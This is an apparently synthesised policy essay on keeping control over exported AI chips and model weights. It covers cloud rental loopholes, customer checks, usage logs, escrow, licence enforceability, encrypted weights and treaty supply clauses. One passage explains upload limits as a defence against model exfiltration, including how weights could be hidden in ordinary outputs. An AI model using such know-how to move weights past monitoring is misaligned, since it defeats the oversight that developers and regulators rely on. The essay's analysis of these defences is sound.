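None of this protects the chips themselves. If the host seizes them, it can wipe the machines and install its own software. It would then be in much the same position as a buyer, but without having paid for the chips or made any promises about them. The supplier might win compensation under an investment treaty years later, but it probably wouldn't get the chips back. American export rules would still apply, but only a control built into the chips could stop the host from using them. This is a reason to include one even in chips that the supplier never plans to sell.

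### Is renting a chip the same as exporting it?

For years, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. It reached this conclusion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS took a similar view of hosted software if foreign users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

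BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence to receive advanced chips wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a US licence to buy the chips, but generally did not need one to rent them from a data centre in Malaysia. In August, a US agency was studying how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

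BIS's rule of November 2026 narrows this gap by regulating the chips, without declaring that cloud access is an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that serves Chinese companies above the rule's limit. BIS also requires a licence if a data centre starts serving them on that scale after it has received the chips. Morrison Foerster point out that the rule, like other American re-export rules, also binds later holders. The rule therefore places an item-bound obligation on the owner of the hardware, though its purpose is to restrict the renter.

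The limit of about 760 H200 chips prevents the largest training runs, because that many chips, at 40 per cent of their top speed, would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But they could still run a finished model for many users. A Chinese company could also rent smaller amounts from several data centres. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, which should make it hard to split a training run across sites, but separate sites can easily run separate copies of a finished model.

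The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos to show people. The same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, so the exemption only works if the provider can tell the two uses apart.

The rule depends on someone exporting the chips or transferring them abroad, so it also seems to exclude chips that have never left the United States. On that reading, it would not cover a Chinese company that rents computing in Virginia. BIS is taking comments on the interim rule until 19 January 2027, so its terms could change.

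The Remote Access Security Act would address the gap more directly by letting BIS regulate remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House passes Remote Access Security Act to limit adversaries remote access*, 2026). On 30 July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) gave a companion bill, still awaiting a Senate vote, a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate.

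The Remote Access Security Act would cover a foreign person who uses a controlled item remotely over a network, but it would not restrict anyone until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote regulations. The research group IAPS argues in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

### Knowing who the customer is

A rule about Chinese customers is useful only if providers can identify those customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft identification rules for cloud providers, and the department proposed them in January 2024. The rules would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

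The department had not finalized the proposal when President Biden left office in January 2025, and it apparently has not done so since. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Voluntary reporting helps when a provider already suspects misuse, but it does not make a reluctant provider look for it.

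The November 2026 rule creates a narrower duty. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. If a Singaporean start-up rents 2,000 chips, for example, the data centre needs to know who owns the start-up. It should probably also ask who will use the computing, since the start-up may be renting it to others.

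A cloud provider has to check a customer's identity and ownership while the account is open. Once the customer has left, the provider can't ask for its ownership papers, and an invented company may have disappeared.

### What could outlast the account

Usage records are the easiest thing to keep, because the supplier already has them. Suppose a customer declares that it trained a model with 10²⁴ operations, but the provider's logs show that it rented 4,000 H200-class chips for 60 days. At 40 per cent of top speed, those chips would have performed about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, eight times the declared amount. The logs give an inspector a precise question to ask and an upper limit on what the customer could have trained there. They don't prove the customer lied, since the chips may have been idle or running finished models. If the customer used several providers, the inspector would need logs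 from all of them.

The customer also needs protection against a supplier that edits its logs after a dispute. Each day the supplier could send an outside body a *hash* of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. An auditor could later recalculate the hash and check that it matches. This would detect later changes but not false entries made before the hash was sent, so the customer should also keep its own bills and records.

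Billing records contain little secret information, but the questions customers send to a hosted model can contain a lot. Some providers promise business customers that they will not keep these questions, and a foreign government would probably insist on the same promise. A workable agreement might require the supplier to keep records of how much computing the customer used for ten years, but to keep the questions for only a few weeks, or longer if it had already opened an investigation.

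A limit on downloads would do more than logs, because it could keep the model on the supplier's machines. The supplier would enforce it by measuring outgoing traffic. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, proposes this method for a related purpose. It relies on text taking up far less space than weights. If a hosted model writes 10 billion tokens a day at about four bytes each, it sends out 40 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Under a limit of 50 gigabytes a day, someone hiding the weights among the ordinary answers could send only 10 gigabytes of them a day and would need 100 days. Over a fast connection with no limit, copying the same file could take less than 15 minutes.

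The limit works better for hosted models than for rented computing power. Customers who rent chips often need to move large files, and a provider can't tell encrypted model weights from encrypted medical scans. To enforce the limit, it would have to inspect the files or restrict them all, and many customers would refuse both. Even a strict limit would not prevent distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

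Another option is *escrow*, in which an outside party holds a sealed copy of the trained model and opens it only after an agreed event, such as an accusation that the customer gave the model to its army. Experts could then test what the model can do or compare it with a suspected copy. Before sealing the copy, the escrow holder could check that the customer had deposited the right file by putting the same questions to it and to the working model. The copy would not show what the customer later did to the model, and storing it would add to the risk of theft.

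Escrow can also protect the recipient. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give its European partners the legal right to use them if necessary. A similar promise for a hosted AI model would be much riskier, because releasing the weights would end the supplier's control for good. The supplier could deposit an older, less capable model instead, which might be enough to keep a tax office or a hospital running.

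A supplier can also write duties about later use into the contract, such as a ban on using the downloaded model for weapons. These duties are the hardest to check because the model now runs on machines the supplier can't see. Logs and an escrowed copy can help show where a suspicious model came from, but someone has to find that model first. There is no comparable way to trace the skills the customer's engineers acquired.

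### Can a customer rely on a service that the supplier can stop?

Supporters of cloud supply have a strong case that it gives the supplier more control over future use. A state with 100,000 chips of its own could finish a large training run after expelling the inspectors. If it rented the same chips in another country, the supplier could cut off its access the same day without breaking into anything, persuading a court or getting the host's permission. Renting also prevents the customer from smuggling the chips, although a data centre's owner could still divert them.

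Recipients object that a supplier can cut off access for any reason, including a third party's politics. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions, which India did not recognise, on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Within days Microsoft, an American company, suspended its services to Nayara because of the sanctions, disrupting the refiner's work. Nayara went to court in Delhi, objecting that it had paid for the services and could no longer reach its own data. Microsoft restored them about a week after the suspension.

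A country that ran its hospitals and tax system on rented AI could suffer much more from a cutoff than from a week without email. India had fuel in store when American deliveries to Tarapur became uncertain, but a cloud customer can't store computing. A cautious government will therefore want some chips of its own for essential services, even if renting is cheaper. If suppliers cut off customers too readily, more governments will want their own chips, and suppliers will lose the control that made renting attractive to them.

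An agreement could reduce the risk by listing the grounds for suspension and requiring notice. But notice also gives the customer time to remove files, and 30 days would be enough to finish the 29-day training run. It would probably be better to set different rules for different uses. As soon as it gave notice, the supplier could stop new training runs and block downloads of weights, while existing public services continued for 90 days. The customer would still need to retrieve its own data in that time, so someone both sides trusted would have to check that the outgoing files contained patient records and not a model.

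## Can use conditions legally attach to model weights?

Once a customer has downloaded a model, the customer can run it on machines the supplier never sees. The supplier may have forbidden military use or resale, but the ban has legal force only if it binds someone. The legal position differs for the company that accepted the terms, for someone who got a copy later, and for a state that made a promise to another state.

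### The company that accepted the terms

The first recipient is the easiest to bind because it has agreed to terms. The consequences of breaking a term depend on whether it is a condition of a licence or only a promise. A licence is permission to do something that the owner of a right could otherwise forbid. A user who breaks a condition of that permission acts without it and infringes the owner's right, while a user who breaks a promise only breaches a contract.

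Two American software cases illustrate the difference between a license condition and a promise. Robert Jacobsen gave away model-railway software on condition that anyone who passed it on kept the credits and noted any changes. A competitor did neither, and in 2008 an appeals court held that Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement. In 2010 another appeals court treated the ban on bots (programs that play for the user) in the online game World of Warcraft as a promise, so a player who used a bot broke a contract but did not infringe copyright.

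A copyright owner can ask a court to stop infringement and, in the United States, can often claim damages without proving a loss. A court normally awards a supplier what a breach of contract cost it. If a customer lends a civilian model to its air force, the supplier may not have lost any money. A court could order the customer to stop, but it has some discretion to refuse.

The terms vary widely. The table compares the Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI uses for gpt-oss-20b, with Meta's licence for Llama 4 and Google's terms for Gemma 3.

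| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | None | A list of banned uses, including military ones | A list of banned uses, including illegal and malicious ones |
| Duties when passing on the weights | Include the licence, keep notices and mark changed files | Include the licence and display "Built with Llama" | Include the terms and make the use limits binding on the next recipient |
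| Models trained on the outputs | No rule | If released, the name must begin with "Llama" | Distilled models count as derivatives, so the limits apply to them too |
| After a breach | No general right to terminate | Meta may terminate, and the holder must then delete the weights | Google may terminate, and the holder must then delete the weights and derivatives |

Google's terms are the closest to a nuclear retransfer clause, because each holder has to obtain a promise from the next. Apache 2.0 is at the other extreme. A developer can publish a list of banned uses alongside it, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the licence's broad grant of rights legally rules out such limits.

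The survival clause in Meta's licence preserves Meta's protection against liability and the choice of Californian law after the licence ends, but not the ban on military use. Meta may not have thought the ban needed to survive, since a former licensee has to delete the weights. But if a former licensee secretly keeps a copy, Meta can complain only about the failure to delete it.

Suppliers can also reserve the right to change the terms later. A buyer that accepts such a clause can't know what its obligations will be in ten years. Newman and Sawicki (2026) warn in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that AI suppliers may use these clauses to settle contested public questions in fine print.

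### Can copyright law defeat a contract?

Even a recipient that clicked "I accept" may have a defence in the United States, because contract law there is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides state law that conflicts with it (*preemption*). If Congress chose to leave something free for anyone to copy, a company arguably shouldn't be able to restrict that copying through standard terms.

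Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, make this argument about AI in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They find that American courts disagree with one another. In 1996 an appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a telephone database that copyright didn't protect, reasoning that a contract binds only the parties to it, unlike a copyright, which binds everyone. In 2022 another rejected a claim by Genius, a song-lyrics website, that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court thought it was trying to use a contract to get the control a copyright owner has.

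A court following the approach in the Genius case would probably not enforce a ban on training a competing model. Henderson and Lemley think a narrow ban on harmful use is more likely to be enforceable, because it restricts what the holder does with the model rather than copying. A ban on military use would probably count as a ban of this kind.

A negotiated supply contract should also be easier to enforce than a website's terms. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social media company X against a firm that had collected public posts from its site, but distinguished X's take-it-or-leave-it terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A government-approved sale of model weights to a foreign company, with lawyers on both sides, would be much closer to the negotiated kind.

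### The holder who never agreed

Suppose the first recipient passes the weights to a second company, or an employee posts them online. The supplier then has three main legal routes to the new holder, each with a gap:

1. Contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and the new holder didn't.
2. Copyright binds everyone, but it may not protect weights.
3. Trade secret law can reach some strangers, but only while the weights are secret.

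Copyright in model weights is in doubt because American law requires a human author. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the model's billions of numbers. Henderson and Lemley compare the developer to someone instructing a commissioned artist. They add that weights are functional, and American copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation.

The stronger argument for copyright in weights is that developers increasingly shape a model on purpose, by selecting examples and correcting its behaviour. A court might one day find enough human creativity in that, though it would still have to address the objection that weights are functional. A weaker argument compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, which copyright protects although nobody writes or reads it directly. Object code is a translation of something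 a programmer wrote, and no human text corresponds to the weights in that way.

Developers could instead try to claim copyright in the training data or in the program that runs the model. Copyright can protect the selection of works in a collection, but gathering most of the public web involves little creative selection. Copyright probably protects the program, but users can write or download a substitute.

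By the middle of 2026, no court had settled whether use conditions legally attach to model weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at Sidley Austin, says that weights are unlikely to be copyrightable and that trade secrets and contracts remain the main protection. It adds that weights probably cannot be patented either, because American patents do not cover bare numbers.

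### Whose copyright might be inside the model?

Recent court cases have focused more on whether weights contain copies of other people's works. In November 2025 a Munich court held that a model's parameters can reproduce song lyrics. Days earlier, the High Court in London had found that an image model's weights held no copies of the pictures used to train it. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* calls the two decisions directly opposed. The US Copyright Office leans towards the Munich view, although *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that the Office cites no case in support.

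If the Munich court is right, a songwriter could have a claim against everyone who downloads the model, because each download makes another copy of the song. The developer gains nothing from this unless it owns the memorised work. In principle, it could train the model to memorise a text of its own, then enforce its copyright in that text against people with whom it has no contract. Henderson and Lemley think developers are unlikely to try this, because doing so would support their opponents' argument. Anyone holding the weights could also remove the text by retraining the model.

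### Secrets and leaks

Trade secret law is more useful while the supplier keeps the weights confidential. An American court can act against a company that acquired a secret it knew, or had reason to know, someone had taken improperly. EU law has a similar rule. A supplier that gave weights to one customer under strict confidentiality could pursue a second company that knowingly bought a stolen copy. It couldn't stop someone who developed a similar model independently.

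A supplier that publishes its weights immediately gives up their secrecy, and a leak can have the same effect. In early 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta sent copyright takedown notices but, according to Henderson and Lemley, eventually gave up as copies spread and some recipients disputed the notices.

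Licence terms also get lost without a leak. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that third parties often make small changes to a released model and then redistribute it in breach of its licence. Someone who downloads the altered version from a page with no terms on it has not agreed to any. Tests may show where the file came from, but proof of origin doesn't create a contract with the person who has it.

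Henderson and Lemley conclude that many restrictions on the use of AI models are probably unenforceable, especially for weights that anyone can download. They knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. Their argument is persuasive for openly released weights, but it applies much less to a confidential sale to a known customer, where the supplier has both a signed contract and a trade secret. They also accept that terms of doubtful legal force can influence large companies, which would rather comply than pay for a long lawsuit. Such terms are unlikely to influence an army or a criminal gang.

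They would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly, since a statute applies even to people who haven't agreed to a licence. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, combines legislation with licence terms. It makes developers require their licensees to preserve hidden labels in AI-generated content. If a licensee disables the labels, the developer must revoke its licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because the statute itself imposes the duty to stop, that duty doesn't depend on the developer having a copyright.

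### Do European or Chinese laws fill the gap?

European copyright law presents similar obstacles, but the EU also has a *database right*, which protects a substantial investment in collecting or presenting data. It lasts fifteen years, and a substantial new investment can start another term. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a January 2024 article on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog, argues that the right could cover weights. If so, a developer could sue over the extraction or reuse of a substantial part of its weights, including in a fine-tuned model, even if it had no contract with the person responsible.

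The article discusses two weak points in this argument. First, a database has to consist of independent items that each have some value separately, and a single weight conveys no information on its own. Second, the EU's top court has held that the investment must go into finding existing material, whereas training creates the weights. The article argues that training organises information already present in the data, which is ingenious but stretches the meaning of a database. Even if European courts agreed, the right belongs only to people and companies based in the EU, so American and Chinese developers generally couldn't use it.

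On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, against a rival, Yiruike, that had not agreed to any terms. Douyin had trained a model that turned users' videos into cartoons. Yiruike offered the same effect with a model whose structure and parameters were nearly identical, and it couldn't show that the two differed in substance. The court rejected Douyin's copyright claim but found for it under unfair competition law, according to The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025).

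The ruling protects a developer's investment against a competitor that copies its model. It would be harder to use against a hospital that broke a resale ban, or against an army, because neither competes with the developer.

### Why courts resist conditions that travel with goods

A supplier might argue that the conditions should bind a new holder who knew about them when it took the file. Manufacturers have tried for more than a century to create servitudes on goods, like those that bind later owners of land.

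Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor, examined these attempts in a 1928 article, *Equitable Servitudes on Chattels* ("chattels" are movable goods). Two years earlier, the Privy Council in London, the highest court for much of the British Empire, had given suppliers some hope. A company had bought a steamship knowing that its former owner had promised a coal company the use of it every summer. The court ordered the new owner not to use the ship in a way that broke the promise. But in 1958 an English judge refused to follow the decision, and it has had little influence on ordinary goods.

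One practical reason is that goods change hands quickly, and trade would be very slow if buyers had to investigate the history of every machine or book. Land, by contrast, stays in one place, and a buyer can usually look up its restrictions in a register.

Molly Shaffer Van Houweling, a law professor at Berkeley, applied this debate to software licences in *The New Servitudes* (2008). She grouped the objections around the difficulty of notifying later holders, past owners' control over the future, and the harm restrictions can do to other people. Notice is slightly easier to give with weights than with most goods, because a file can include its own terms, though whoever copies it can remove them. Control by past owners is as great a danger for a model as for a machine, since a supplier that no longer exists can't agree to relax a condition.

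How much a use restriction could harm others depends on what it prohibits. A ban on building a competing product protects the supplier but harms the public, whereas a ban on developing biological weapons protects everyone. A court could base an exception on this difference, but courts have usually asked whether a restriction can bind later owners of goods at all, without ranking restrictions by how useful they are.

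Suppliers have also tried to reach later buyers through patents and copyright, but under the doctrine of *exhaustion*, the first sale of an item ends some of the patent or copyright owner's rights over it. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and not to resell them. Impression Products bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights had ended with the first sale, even for cartridges sold abroad. Lexmark could still enforce its contracts with the original customers.

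The EU's top court reached a related result for downloads in *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012). Oracle let customers download its software and use it indefinitely for a single fee, under a licence that forbade transfer. The court treated this as a sale, so a customer could resell its copy despite the licence. A customer that did so had to make its own copy unusable, and the court admitted that checking this could be difficult.

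Weights may not count as software for this purpose, but after this case, a company that sells permanent use of a model in Europe for one payment might lose control over resale, even if a court decided that copyright protected the weights. Renting the model for a fixed period would be safer. Neither ruling lets a buyer make and sell additional copies, because exhaustion applies only to the copy the owner sold. If copyright doesn't cover weights at all, only a contract or a duty of confidence could stop the buyer from copying or reselling them.

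### A promise by a state

A state can bind itself by agreement even where none of these property rights apply. North Korea's duty to keep its research reactor under inspection came from its agreement with the IAEA and did not depend on who owned the reactor. Two governments could agree that one will keep a supplied model out of military use and let nobody transfer it abroad without the other's consent. Such a promise can cover uranium, and it could equally cover model weights that have no copyright protection.

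A promise made in a treaty avoids some problems of a contract with a foreign ministry. A ministry may claim immunity from another country's courts, although many countries deny immunity for commercial deals. A later government can also cancel a ministry's contract more easily than it can disown a treaty.

A treaty between states doesn't usually bind private companies directly. The recipient state has to write the promise into its own law, perhaps by making it a crime to use or transfer the model without a permit. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent. It requires each member to forbid people on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids the state to do, and to make violations a crime. A similar law on model weights would bind a company that found the file online as well as the one that first received it.

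National constitutions may limit what a government can promise. In the United States, a ban on publishing weights could be challenged under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that weights have a weak claim to this protection because they instruct a machine rather than communicate with a person. It also argues that the algorithms people write to train models are probably protected. An American promise to keep a model file secure would therefore be easier to put into law than a promise to stop researchers from explaining how they made the model.

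The wording also determines whether the state is responsible for a leak. If the state promised only to take reasonable precautions, it may have kept its word even if the model was stolen. If it promised that no copy would leave the country, it has broken that promise once one does, however careful it was. A company that receives the stolen file in a third country made no such promise, and its government may not have made one either.

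After falling out with the supplier, the recipient state could repeal the law that bound its companies. The state's own duty under the treaty would continue if the treaty provided for that, but the companies could then do as they liked with the model, and the supplier's complaint would be against the state.

### Perfect copies and locked weights

Even a state that honoured its promise would have trouble proving that it had. Weights, unlike plutonium, can't be accounted for by quantity, and returning a disk doesn't show that no copies remain.

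Encryption could give the supplier something to count again. The supplier would send the weights as an encrypted file, which is useless without a key. Before releasing the key, it would require a signed report from the recipient's server that the chip is genuine and runs approved software. The server would then decrypt the weights only inside a protected part of the machine that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

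If the supplier authorised 200 servers, it could keep a list of them, and the number of copies the recipient had of the encrypted file wouldn't matter. The supplier could stop renewing the keys instead of asking for the file back. The keys would have to expire by themselves, as with licences for chips.

The protection is easier to defeat for weights than for chips. A state may have to repeat a physical attack on every chip, but it needs to break into only one authorised server to get readable weights, which it can then copy as often as it likes. Researchers extracted processor signing keys cheaply in 2025, so a supplier shouldn't expect this protection to hold against a capable state for long.

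The law may offer little help against someone who breaks the lock. American law forbids bypassing access controls on copyrighted works, but copyright may not cover weights. The supplier could package the weights with copyrighted software and argue that the lock protects both. According to Chambers, encryption also helps show that the supplier took reasonable steps to keep a trade secret. But trade secret law generally permits reverse engineering of a lawfully obtained product. The supplier would therefore want the contract to forbid it, and American courts disagree about whether to enforce such a ban.

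Locked weights are also less useful to the buyer, which can't fine-tune the model or examine how it works unless the supplier's software allows this. Like a cloud customer, the buyer could lose the model if the supplier refuses to renew its access. The lock also doesn't prevent distillation.

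## What would a lasting supply condition in an AI agreement need to contain?

Governments can make promises to each other about chips as well as model files. Several published proposals would have them exchange such promises, usually by offering AI chips in return for safety rules. The proposals cover joining an agreement more fully than leaving one. Finke points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that researchers have paid little attention to how such an agreement would end.

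### What a departing state would keep

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes an AI agreement loosely modeled on the NPT. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep advanced chips and cloud computing away from non-members. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from the best hardware and software. O'Keefe notes that a badly designed scheme could let a state "defect from the agreement but still walk away with shared assets", such as chips and model weights. He calls for technical and political tools to prevent this but leaves their design open.

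Other proposals also rely on refusing future supplies. The Secure Chips Agreement described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would give each advanced chip an identity number, track who holds it, build in safeguards and deny such chips to countries that don't join. A draft treaty from 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, lets a state withdraw on six months' notice, but its withdrawal article has no rule on the chips or models the state would keep. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a member that later decides to break the agreement.

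The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has gone furthest in setting terms for exit. Its draft treaty, in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would presume approval for AI chip sales to members and denial for sales to non-members. A member could leave on twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or permanently disable every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that train models about as fast as the H200. It would also have to give up its chip-making equipment. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still lists this "orderly withdrawal" among the draft's main features.

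The article on withdrawal doesn't mention compensation or model weights. It requires the departing state to help certify that it can no longer train or run dangerous systems, which ought to cover the weights. But a state could surrender every large cluster and still run a copy of a model with a trillion weights on chips the treaty let it keep. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them.

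The duty to hand over the chips also falls entirely within the notice period. If the state stopped cooperating in the second month and left in the twelfth, it would be responsible for breaking the treaty. Whether it would still have to give up the chips is less clear, because the draft has no survival clause. The draft is also much broader than a supply condition, since it would take away chips the state made itself.

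Two proposals from 2026 have other aims. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint, US-led project to build AI that can do nearly all human work. Each founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres and hold part of the encrypted model weights. These controls are mainly meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the British Prime Minister's Office in November 2026, sets out four principles for an international "Manchester Compact", including human control and independent checks. None of the four principles covers the supply of chips or what happens when a country leaves.

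### A model clause

A clause covering supplied chips could fill the gap without a worldwide treaty. The supplier and recipient governments might agree to the following.

1. Items covered: These terms apply to every chip whose serial number is on the attached list, and to any replacement. A broken chip stays on the list until an inspector certifies its destruction.
2. Permitted use: The recipient will use the chips only for civilian work. It will get the inspectors' approval before any training run above an agreed amount of computing.
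3. Derived models: The ban on military use also covers any model trained with more than an agreed amount of computing on the listed chips, and every modified copy of that model.
4. Re-export: The recipient needs the supplier's written consent before it sends a listed chip or the weights of a covered model abroad, or rents the chips to a foreign user. The new holder must first accept these terms.
5. Inspection: Before the first delivery, the recipient will sign a separate inspection agreement. It will last as long as these terms apply to anything the recipient holds, whatever treaties the recipient has left.
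6. Return or shutdown: The supplier may demand the chips back, or have the inspectors disable them, if the recipient blocks inspection, breaks the limits on use, transfers an item without consent or leaves the AI treaty. If the recipient has kept to the terms, the supplier will pay the chips' market value.
7. Duration: The terms end for a chip eight years after delivery, or sooner if the recipient returns or destroys it under inspection. They end for a model when an outside panel finds that freely available models can match it.
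8. Supplier default: If the supplier stops promised deliveries, repairs or licence renewals without a reason listed here, the recipient may buy elsewhere and claim compensation. The limits on use and the inspections continue for the chips it already has.

The list of items is modeled on the inventories in item-specific nuclear safeguards. Chips are easier to list than uranium but also easier to write off, since a state could report a thousand working chips as broken and move them elsewhere. A retired chip would therefore count as working until someone has certified its destruction, a rule taken from MIRI's draft.

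The limits on use are modeled on the peaceful-use promises in nuclear agreements. A nuclear explosive is fairly easy to define, but the same chips can train a medical model or a military one, so the clause adds a ceiling on computing. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². A fixed ceiling becomes less strict over time because better methods get more out of the same computing. The draft therefore lets a technical body change the numbers, subject to an American or Chinese veto. A state that has left the agreement has no say in that body's decisions, so a supply clause should instead let a panel that both sides chose at the start change the numbers.

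The German-Brazilian agreement, which covered plants built with supplied know-how, is the precedent for covering derived models. An AI agreement would test for an amount of computing instead of a shared technical process.

Nuclear and arms agreements normally require the supplier's consent to re-export, and American chip rules already restrict re-exports strictly. The January 2026 rule on sales to China relaxed the policy only for direct exports from the United States. Re-exports and transfers of the same chips to or within China still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An AI agreement would also need to treat renting as a transfer, since a foreign army can use a chip without moving it.

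The right of return comes from Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, and the payment comes from the US agreement with India. Payment matters because the sums are large. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them would have cost around $3 billion. Chips, unlike a reactor, can be shipped back. At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers, which a recipient could ship in about four months at a rate of about 100 servers a day. The inspectors should disable the chips before shipping starts so that none can be used in a last training run.

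Tarapur is the reason for the clause on supplier default, which defines the remedy that India's later agreements left undefined. The problem is more urgent with AI because chips with expiring licences would stop working within months if the supplier refused to renew them. An outside body should therefore hold enough licence renewals to keep the chips running for perhaps a year while the two sides argue.

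### Why the inspection agreement has to come first

Suppose a state joins an AI treaty in 2027, imports 100,000 H200-class chips in 2028 and leaves the treaty in 2030. What happens next depends on what it signed:

- If the treaty was the only basis for inspection, the inspectors' right to enter ended when the state left.
- If the state promised to negotiate a new inspection agreement after leaving, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines suggest, the inspectors have to wait for its signature. At 40 per cent of top speed, the chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.
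- If the state signed a separate agreement in 2028, the inspectors have the same right to enter the day after it leaves as they had the day before.

The timing matters because the buyer still wants the chips in 2028. By 2030 it has them, and the supplier has much less to offer in return for a signature. The separate agreement should also take effect at the first delivery, not stay suspended while the treaty is in force. The treaty and the agreement could use the same inspectors and list of chips, so nobody would have to rebuild the inventory during a crisis.

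The article setting the supply condition's duration should mention only the chips and models. If the condition also depended on treaty membership or continued supply, it would end just when the supplier needed it.

The AI agreement could also state that an inspection under it doesn't concede that anyone's withdrawal was valid. This would avoid a problem the IAEA has had in North Korea, where relying on the older reactor agreement would imply that the country had validly left the NPT. Finke leaves disputed withdrawals out of his analysis, but they are likely enough that negotiators should plan for them.

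### Who inspects after exit?

The treaty body's own inspectors are probably the best choice, as long as they work under the separate agreement. They would already know the sites and be less provocative than officials from the supplier state. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan as a precedent. It isn't a party to the NPT but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States. An international body can therefore inspect a state outside its treaty if that state separately agrees.

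However, a treaty body may not outlive its treaty. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States left it in 2019. An AI treaty that depended on the United States and China could collapse in the same way, leaving no staff to carry out the separate agreement. The supply clause should name a replacement for the treaty body, such as another international agency or a group of inspectors from countries that both sides accept.

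The supplier should keep a right to inspect as a last resort. Its engineers know the chips best, but a government that has just quarrelled with the supplier will suspect them of spying. A supplier may also let such a right go unused for decades, as Norway did.

Intelligence agencies can monitor a state without its permission. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect national agencies to look for violations and report them to an international body, as they do with nuclear programmes. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Agencies could therefore discover that a departing state had moved most of its chips to a new site. They would be much less likely to find a few dozen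 chips running a dangerous model in an office building, or to learn what a known data centre was computing.

### How long should the terms last?

A nuclear supplier can tie its conditions to the life of the material, because plutonium remains dangerous for thousands of years. A fixed term is easier to justify for chips. If the best new chips double in speed every two years, those sold eight years from now will be sixteen times as fast as today's. A fleet of 100,000 chips that lost 3 to 9 per cent of its chips each year would have 47,000 to 78,000 left by then, equivalent to only about 2,900 to 4,900 new ones. Inspecting tens of thousands of old chips to control that much computing would not be worth the effort if anyone could buy the same capacity new.

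The case for a fixed term is only that other people would have the same capability by the time a fleet is eight years old. The fleet could still do harm. This case fails if the surrounding treaty restricts new chips. MIRI's draft would limit production and restrict research into better designs, so old chips would keep their value for much longer. The terms should then last until an inspector certifies that each chip has been destroyed.

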